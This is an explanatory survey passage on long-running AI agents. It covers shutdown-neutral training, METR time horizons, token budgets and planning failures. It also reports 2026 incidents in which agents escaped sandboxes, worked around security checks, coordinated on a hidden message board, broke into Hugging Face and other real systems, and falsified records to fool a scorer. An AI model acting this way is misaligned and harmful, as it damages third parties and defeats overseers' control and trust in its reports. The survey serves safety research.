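The philosopher Elliott Thornley and colleagues proposed a narrower change, which removes only an agent's reason to make its own run longer or shorter. Thorstad (2026) sets out the argument behind it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In 2024 Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will reliably try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent cares about the outcome and not about whether it tampered with the button. An agent with no preference between short and long runs would lack this motive.

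Thornley's rule is that an agent may prefer one run to another only if both last equally long. A coffee robot that followed it would prefer a 100-step run with eight deliveries to one with five. It would have no preference between either of those runs and a 200-step run with twenty deliveries. The robot can still plan to the end of whatever run it gets, so it isn't short-sighted.

In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small gridworlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to extend the run. The training reward paid an agent less for a run length that it had already chosen often, which pushed it to vary the length at random. The researchers then scored the agents on two measures:

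Neutrality = −Σ p(l) · log₂ p(l)

Usefulness = Σ p(l) · C(l) / C*(l)

Here p(l) is the chance that a run has length l, C(l) is the average number of coins the agent collects in runs of that length, and C*(l) is the highest average any agent could achieve in those runs. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 percent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

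Thorstad points out that an agent can get full marks for usefulness while collecting fewer coins than an ordinary agent. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers two. An ordinary agent always extends the run and collects two. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5, yet both get full marks because they collect everything available in the time they have. If the long run offered 101 coins, the neutral agent would average 51. With two possible run lengths, it still gets at least half of what the ordinary agent gets, but with more lengths its share can be smaller. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

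Thorstad argues that whether this drawback is worth accepting depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown, and considers the existing evidence for strong resistance weak. Neutrality also does not prevent other multi-step hacks. A neutral coffee robot would still carry the desk sensor to the kitchen, because doing so earns more points in a run of any given length, as long as the run is long enough to make up for the trip.

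## Language-model agents on longer tasks, 2025–2026

Myopic training is a precaution against agents that plan well over many steps. Language-model agents also fail at long jobs for simpler reasons, such as forgetting part of the task or choosing each step without checking where it leads. The best-known measure of their progress is the length of the tasks they can finish, but it doesn't show why they fail at longer ones.

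### METR's time horizon

METR's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it:

1. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on experts' estimates.
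2. The agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and text.
3. Reviewers check the runs for reward hacks and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon. If b is 1, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours has an 80 percent horizon of one hour.

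A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

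| Model | METR added it | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The two Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The GPT-6 figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Faisal puts the current rate at one doubling every 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year.

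The individual values are much less certain than the trend. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the test had few very long tasks, that the human completion times for many of those were guessed rather than measured, and that the model was already solving most of METR's tasks. METR had tried to address this in January with its Time Horizon 1.1 update, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

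Uncertainty in the human times also makes the horizons uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without treating those times as exact. If METR's testers were unusually fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 12 hours could then be 5 or 28 hours. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because a task that some people fail is probably harder than the successful times suggest. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, as expected, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate.

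METR fitted its curve on the assumption that multiplying a task's human completion time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty, which may not be true. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a flexible curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly got harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

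METR extended its test again in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update and adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to work with a checkable result, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

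### How the token budget changes the result

Evaluations often limit the number of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, before stopping an agent. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of how much this limit matters, in which the same models attempted the same tasks with small and large token budgets. In the cybersecurity tests, the best models' 80 percent horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

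AISI's explanation is that long tasks use more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, it plotted the fewest tokens any agent had needed against the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long took 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. (AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, which would mean much steeper growth.) A fixed token budget is therefore most likely to run out on the longest tasks, and the test then records a failure even if the agent was on course to succeed. Models needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens to complete one simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours.

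The token budget also changes how fast progress appears to be. For models from the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens. AISI found that until late 2025, many models soon stopped improving however many tokens they could use, because they lost track of the state of the task or couldn't recover from a failure.

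Tokens aren't the only limit on recent models either. With 20 times the budget, the horizon grew only sevenfold. If the tokens needed grow no faster than the length of the task, that budget should have been enough for tasks at least 20 times as long. Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

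More tokens don't always mean a longer run, because an evaluator can divide them among several separate attempts. AISI's horizons aren't comparable with METR's, which use a 50 percent success rate and mostly software tasks. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, so token limits should affect its figures less.

### Lengthening a task in depth and breadth

The time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how many steps it has. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to vary only the number of steps. Their benchmark, HORIZON, defines a task's length as the fewest actions that would complete it. Finding and buying a pair of wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes fifty actions and fails.

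HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. *Depth extension* inserts steps that even a perfect agent couldn't skip. In operating-system tasks, each extension typically adds one or two permission checks, and in database tasks it may add two or three filtering operations. *Breadth extension* joins several independent tasks into one and adds the work of keeping them separate. A robot arm that stacks cubes and then lines up spheres may have to check that it hasn't knocked the cubes over. Three purchases of eight actions each, plus two actions for switching between them, would make a task of 26 actions.

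The operating system and database tasks add depth, while the web browsing and simulated robot tasks add breadth, so the four settings are hard to compare. METR wouldn't count three purchases as a longer task. A failure on the third purchase may reflect only one more chance to fail, whereas an inserted permission check can affect every later step.

GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models produced more than 3,100 trajectories on these tasks. Success fell in all four settings, but at very different lengths. A robot agent could reliably move a single coloured cube but fail completely when a task needed three moves in a row, while web agents handled similar numbers of steps well. The researchers therefore gave up on finding a single length at which agents break down.

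They sorted the failures into seven categories.

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent misses a change or an error. The computer refuses a command, and the agent carries on as if it had worked. |
| Instruction | The agent misreads the request. Told to put a block in a bowl of a different colour, it picks the matching bowl. |
| False assumption | The agent takes something for granted, such as a column that it expects in every database table. |
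| Planning error | The agent picks the wrong steps or the wrong order. It deletes a backup before it has finished copying the data. |
| History error accumulation | Earlier mistakes carry over into later steps. |
| Memory limitation | The agent's memory can't keep hold of what the task requires. |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent loses a constraint that it received earlier. |

One run can belong to several categories. For example, an agent may forget a constraint and make a bad plan as a result. Wang and colleagues want the labels to record both failures, because reminding the agent of the constraint might fix the plan.

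People couldn't read thousands of long records, so a language model did most of the labelling. To check it, experts labelled 40 trajectories. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if two labellers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The experts scored 0.61 with each other, and the model scored 0.84 with the experts. If labellers would agree half the time by chance, those scores correspond to agreement in about 80 and 92 percent of cases.

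As tasks got longer, planning and memory failures came to dominate. This fits the idea that longer tasks differ in kind from shorter ones, rather than just offering more chances to make mistakes. But this shift was measured using failure labels that people checked in about one run in eighty, and the experts often disagreed about the labels.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that scaling up the models won't be enough, and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. Their experiment can't show this, because it compares short and long tasks for a fixed set of models. METR's figures are a reason for caution, since the longest time horizon it measured rose from about two hours for GPT-5 to about a working week for GPT-6 Astra in little over a year. However, developers changed much besides the models' size in that time.

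### When agents plan too little

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that agents fail at planning because they hardly plan at all, rather than because they plan badly. They think a model that reasons step by step usually picks whichever next step looks best, without working out what it leads to. They call this a *greedy* policy. In robotics terms, its look-ahead is close to zero however long the task is.

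They tested the idea on questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. To find where the director of a certain film was born, for example, it would go from the film to the director and from the director to a town. Each network contained a path to the right answer, and nothing in it changed or was hidden. The model (Llama 3.1 8B, a small one) and the scores for each step stayed the same. The researchers varied only how the agent used those scores:

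- The single-step agent took the link with the best score.
- Beam search kept several of the best-scoring partial paths at once.
- The look-ahead agent simulated a few more links before it chose.

As questions required more links, accuracy fell quickly for the single-step agent and beam search, and more slowly with look-ahead. Much of the loss came from the first step. The researchers found that the single-step agent and beam search often chose *myopic traps*, links that score well immediately but lead to a poor part of the network.

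The most convincing evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers controlled the agents' first choice. The three methods did about equally well when every agent had to take a correct first link, and all three failed when every agent was forced into a trap. The first choice therefore caused most of the difference between the methods. After making their own mistakes, the single-step agent and beam search rarely recovered, while the look-ahead agent often did.

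The paper also proves that for any reward M, there is an environment in which a greedy agent earns nothing and the best agent earns at least M. Keeping more options open doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the coffee robot is at a junction of six corridors and its search keeps the five that look best. If the only corridor that leads to the kitchen looks worst, the search drops it at the first step. Keeping seven corridors would fix this junction, but the search could fail the same way at a junction of eight. In some environments where every greedy agent earns nothing, looking one step ahead is enough to earn the maximum reward. More distant rewards require looking further ahead.

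The researchers' method, FLARE, combines this kind of look-ahead with receding-horizon control. With it, the small Llama model often beat the much larger GPT-4o using step-by-step reasoning.

These results show that some failures on long tasks come from looking too few steps ahead, which is the reverse of the problem myopic training addresses. They don't show that reasoning models in general are greedy, because the researchers built the single-step agent to take the best-scoring link, and a model that writes a long chain of reasoning can consider consequences before it acts. Look-ahead also had an unusual advantage because the agent simulated its moves on the true network. Planners with learned world models lose accuracy as they look further ahead, and an agent working on a real computer has to guess what its commands will do.

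### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Too little planning can't explain every failure on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, which required no planning. Errors in a model's own history still made further errors more likely, except in models that reasoned at length before answering.

Suppose an agent with a constant failure rate makes an error on 1 percent of steps. Another starts at the same rate, but after its first error it makes errors on 5 percent of steps.

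| Steps | Chance of no errors, either agent | Average errors, constant rate | Average errors, rate rises to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 10 | 46 |

An agent whose errors make further errors more likely has the same chance of a perfect run as one without this effect, because the two behave identically until the first error. The effect therefore makes no difference on tasks that a single error ruins. It matters on tasks where the agent could have recovered, because it makes recovery harder. Correcting the agent's record, as Sinha and colleagues did, or restarting the agent from a clean summary could reduce the effect without a better model.

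METR's results also depart from a constant rate in another way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3 percent of the time, rather than about two-thirds. So a 50 percent success rate depends mostly on which tasks the agent can do, and much less on luck in a particular run.

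The two findings are compatible. Sinha and colleagues found that errors within a run cluster after the first one. In METR's comparison across tasks, failures cluster on the tasks that contain something GPT-5 couldn't do. An engineer who assumes errors are independent would predict neither pattern, and would expect too much from running the agent again. Retrying helps on the third of tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds, but not on the third where it always fails.

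### Incoherence or a wrong goal

Whether failures repeat also matters for a larger dispute about AI risk. An agent that steadily pursues a wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, whereas one that loses the thread should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues turned this into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the average error into two parts. In its simplest form, the split is

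error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* here means the share of the error that comes from variance.

If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4, no variance and an incoherence of 0 percent. A model that alternates between 6 and 14 is right on average, so all its error is variance and its incoherence is 100 percent. Both have an average squared error of 16. Averaging many answers would remove the second model's error but not the first's.

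Hägele and colleagues found that, across the tasks and models they tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models weren't consistently more coherent, and in several settings they were less coherent than smaller ones. The researchers infer that future failures on long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

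That inference is open to objection because incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while the consistent part of the error stays the same. If a longer task leaves the squared bias at 4 and raises the variance from 4 to 12, incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent. A consistent error also doesn't have to involve a goal. A greedy agent that enters the same trap on every attempt has a large bias only because it doesn't look ahead.

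The measure is least informative about rare failures. If each run either succeeds or fails, and a fraction e of runs fail, the squared bias is e² and the variance is e(1 − e), so incoherence is 1 − e. An agent that deliberately sabotaged one run in fifty would count as 98 percent incoherent. OpenAI's o3, which planned a hack in 14 of 20 attempts in METR's 2025 test, would count as 30 percent incoherent. However, this arithmetic doesn't explain the main finding. Failures usually become more common as tasks get longer, which would lower a yes-or-no score like this one, but Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose.

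Varied behaviour can also serve a single aim. An agent that edits the tests in one run and copies a stored answer in the next has behaved inconsistently, but both hacks raise its score. To tell such an agent from a confused one, researchers would have to compare what the failed runs achieved as well as how much the answers varied. Runs that failed in unrelated ways and gained the agent nothing would support the view that these failures resemble industrial accidents. The variety would offer little reassurance if the runs kept ending with a higher score or wider access for the agent.

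## Long-running agents that crossed set limits in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several runs, lasting hours or days, in which agents gained access that nobody had given them. These incidents are some of the most direct evidence of how autonomous systems fail over long runs. They are weaker evidence about planning, because an agent can run for days while choosing each step by what looks promising at that moment.

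### A model that kept trying

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the model behaved in limited use inside the company. When earlier models reached the limits of their *sandbox*, the closed computing environment meant to contain them, they stopped and went back to the user. This model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways out of the sandbox.

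In one case, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to OpenAI's internal chat, but the contest's rules required entrants to submit them on a public site. The model followed the contest's rules, and after about an hour it found a way past the sandbox and published the result. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it to set new records.

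Earlier models had failed to find a way out and given up on the public entry. They had apparently resolved the conflicting instructions the same way, so the new model differed mainly in how long it kept trying.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model worked around the check and told the user it was doing so.

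OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. Its researchers found that their models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. OpenAI also began monitoring whole trajectories and gave users more control, then restored limited access. In replays of a few earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the improvement can't all be attributed to better memory. OpenAI gave no figures for how quickly memory declined or how often the model had crossed a limit.

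### The Hugging Face break-in

A much larger case began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It intended them to work separately and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, by exploiting security flaws and using login details that other people had left exposed.

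METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why the agents acted as they did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared software service into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of those involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

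Many of the agents had tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the main causes.

Within hours, the agents had worked out the flags using a forbidden method. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found each flag, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI's scorer never checked the method, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest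 hour, about 60 percent were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 percent wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. A language model classified the motives, and METR did not have time to check the results closely.

METR found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, so forgotten instructions don't explain it. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. A handful considered alerting a person, but none did. Agents also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records METR examined, in small tests of ways to deceive the scorer. METR found little reasoning about hiding from people. However, it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the records, and could not rule out that the model's summaries were misleading.

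OpenAI has come closest to measuring how run length matters. It gave agents different budgets for reasoning, and those with larger budgets were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. A longer run would have this effect even if an agent's behaviour never changed, because a small constant risk adds up over time. Long runs make agents worse only if the risk per hour rises. OpenAI found that agents turned to more forbidden methods as time went on, but an agent that tries the permitted methods first would do the same once it had exhausted them.

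Training had also encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some of its training tasks were faulty. One required an agent to set a particular time on a social media post, which the interface didn't allow. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received its reward. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents tried to probe the surrounding systems increasingly often.

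People also missed several warnings. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that it could continue. Heavy traffic from agents brought down the shared service on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing three days later. The company did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

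### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to review their own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. In September, it revised that view and added a fourth incident, from January.

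All four incidents occurred in hacking exercises from the same outside supplier. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope. Each run involved a single agent and lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What went wrong with the task | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
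| Claude Mythos 5 | It reached the real internet early in the run | Published a harmful software package and entered a company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Searched for the target and broke into an unrelated system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It failed to find the flag in about 1,800 actions | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | The company's system stopped responding |
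| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took control of an outside machine | It ran out of tokens |

Anthropic found that the models were reckless, continuing with the task even when this could do harm, and that they explained away evidence that the systems were real. It found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. It considers the incidents more severe than its earlier cases but not a new kind of misalignment.

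The evidence of biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed the model's observations from the run to fresh copies of it, one at a time, the copies classified 79 percent as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described only 1 percent that way.

This bias grew during the run. Mythos 5 chose its plan at about the 67th action and published the package at about the 1,400th. Researchers paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing the plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88 percent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and close to zero by publication. Having more chances to fail can't explain that decline. The rate later jumped to about 40 percent when software replaced the model's history with a summary, although it had dropped after an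 earlier summary.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 would follow a reminder to stay within the systems named in its task. It inserted the reminder near points where the model had taken harmful actions, then let the model continue.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder lost more than half its effect in three turns, too soon for a long-run memory failure to be the cause. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent actions influence it more than the instruction does.

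Giving the internal research model a usable way to quit made a large difference. When Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model quit within four turns of losing its target in every replay. But once it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

The same model's decision to leave the real company alone may have been luck. In replays from the moment it recognised the company, without the option to quit, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions in about 43 percent of runs. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might carry on indefinitely.

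### Persistence and planning

Suppose the coffee robot comes to a locked door. A persistent robot may get in by trying the handle repeatedly, then the other doors, then the windows, without planning far ahead. A robot with a longer look-ahead might get in by fetching the master key, because it predicts that the key will open the door later.

Persistence alone can make a rare failure likely. If each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 percent chance of success, an agent that makes 300 attempts has about a 95 percent chance of getting through, even if it never plans beyond the next attempt.

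Persistence explains most of the evidence from 2026 better than planning does. METR described the agents' evasion of security checks as fairly myopic, since they mostly worked around whatever blocked their next move. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something useful there. Mythos 5 is a less clear case. It pursued one plan for more than 1,300 actions before publishing its package, but the plan itself was short, and most of those actions were attempts to register an account in different ways.

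The group projects on OpenAI's message board are the best evidence of planning. An agent called PHASEONE10841 started the main board and later handed its notes to an agent with a larger budget, which then gave out hundreds of assignments. The projects could therefore outlast the agents that began them. Some agents risked ending their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer.

The detour inequality can't explain those sacrifices, because a benefit that arrives after an agent's run ends adds nothing to that agent's reward at any γ. Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing, so they had little to lose. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents worked together with permission, which may also explain why they helped each other.

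### What a controlled comparison would vary

These incidents involved different models, tasks, budgets and security, and none was an experiment on planning horizon. Measuring the effect of horizon would require changing one factor at a time.

| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More chances to fail | The length of the run | The rate of violations per hour stays the same, and the total grows with the run |
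| Forgotten instructions | How recently the agent was reminded of the limit | Regular reminders bring long runs down to the violation rate of short ones |
| Persistence | How strongly training rewards stopping when blocked | Agents that learned to stop commit few violations, however long they may run |
| Longer planning | Look-ahead or optimisation horizon, and the delay before a violation pays off | Only agents with longer horizons commit violations that pay off late |
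| Weak test environment | Whether the task is solvable, the barriers hold and the agent can quit | Violations nearly disappear in a sound environment |

Developers have done parts of this. Anthropic varied the reminders and the option to quit. It also compared Mythos 5 with a version that had more alignment training, some of it on impossible tasks where only stopping earned a reward. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, the version with more training averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym. A long run alone therefore doesn't make an agent cross its limits. But nobody has published a test that varies only run length or only how far ahead an agent plans.

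### New failures or old faults

Long runs appear to produce failures that short tests miss. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company only after about 1,800 actions, and the internal research model looked for other targets only after its original target had shut down at 24 hours. A test that ended sooner would have found nothing wrong. The message board also depended on many agents running at the same time. Anthropic now plans tests that last thousands of turns, include impossible tasks and involve several agents.

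Most of the underlying faults were familiar. One agent had conflicting instructions, many had impossible tasks, and another couldn't quit when it tried to. The sandboxes had gaps, and training had rewarded cheating. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Most of what the agents did came from old faults, and long runs help explain why earlier tests missed it. Fixing the tests won't be enough, because ordinary work also includes impossible tasks and conflicting instructions. In 150 simulated exercises with no permitted solution, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in 31 and 33 percent. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, since the program running the exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer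 models did serious harm only after concluding that their surroundings were simulated. That was true in these exercises, but Mythos 5 had concluded the same thing while on the real internet.

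## Limits on how long an agent may plan or run, 2023–2026

Two of Anthropic's four incidents ended when the agent reached a limit. Claude Mythos 5's session timed out and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of tokens, but both had already broken into outside systems. Developers can apply such limits to any model without retraining it or working out why it misbehaves. How much a limit helps depends on which length it restricts and how strict it is.

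### Which length each limit shortens

| Limit | How it works | Length it bounds | What can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run limit | Software ends the job after a fixed time | Task length | Starting another run |
| Forced check-in | The agent stops at intervals and waits for a person | Commitment length | A person who approves everything |
| Step or token budget | The agent can take only so many actions or process so much text | Task length, and look-ahead if the budget covers thinking before each action | Packing more into each step |
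| Fresh session | Software clears the history and the agent starts again | Task length within one session | Notes that the agent leaves for its next session |

Training sets the optimisation horizon before the agent is run, so none of these limits changes it. An agent trained to value distant rewards still values them in a short run, but it has less time to collect them.

A step limit can make a detour pointless. Without discounting, an agent limited to 150 steps has no reason to take a 100-step detour that doubles its reward per step. The same limit wouldn't discourage an equally long detour that multiplies the reward per step by ten, because that detour increases total reward in any task longer than 111 steps.

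Run limits also reduce the number of attempts a persistent agent can make. If each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 percent chance of success, cutting an agent from 300 attempts to 50 lowers its chance of getting through from about 95 percent to 40 percent. But if a user starts six separate runs of 50 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is again about 95 percent.

A forced check-in fits the definition of commitment length only loosely, because an agent that types commands already sees the result of each one and replans. The check-in adds something the agent can't learn from the computer, which is whether a person still wants it to continue. But frequent check-ins take a lot of people's time. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions before it attacked a real company. A check-in after every ten would have meant about 180 interruptions, or about three hours of someone's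 time at a minute each.

Fresh sessions limit what an agent carries over from earlier work rather than how far ahead it plans. They remove the record of its earlier mistakes and hacks, since that record can make further ones more likely. They also remove whatever the agent had learned about the job, unless it keeps notes, which may carry over the same problems.

### Microsoft's cap on Bing chats

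An early public case of a run limit involved a chat feature in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which the company opened to a limited group of testers in February 2023. Within about a week, users reported that the chatbot became irritable in long conversations. Prakash (2023) describes a conversation in which it wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist.

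Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, that Bing could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suspected this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

Microsoft then limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the history "so the model won't get confused".

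A chatbot's user can already respond after every reply, so more check-ins couldn't have solved this problem. The cap had little to do with planning. It forced users to start a new session before the history grew long enough to cause confusion.

Microsoft justified the cap by reporting that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Fifty messages make about 25 turns, so the 1 percent figure doesn't show how many conversations the cap would cut short.

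Microsoft soon began to relax the cap.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 5 | 50 |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| Around 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft promised to bring back longer chats when it first raised the limit, according to Neowin's *Microsoft expands new Bing chat limits, with major improvements coming Thursday*. It then worked on the cause of the trouble. Its changes included tags that helped the model keep track of who had said what, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. By June, the cap was 30 turns per chat, twice the length at which the trouble had first appeared (Neowin, *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*, 2023). This shows that Microsoft had become more confident in the chatbot, but not how often long chats still went wrong.

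### A proposed ban on capable long-term planners

Microsoft could raise its cap gradually because users saw the chatbot's faults and reported them. Five researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were more worried about systems that would hide their faults. Their paper, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, April 2024), proposed banning what they called long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability.

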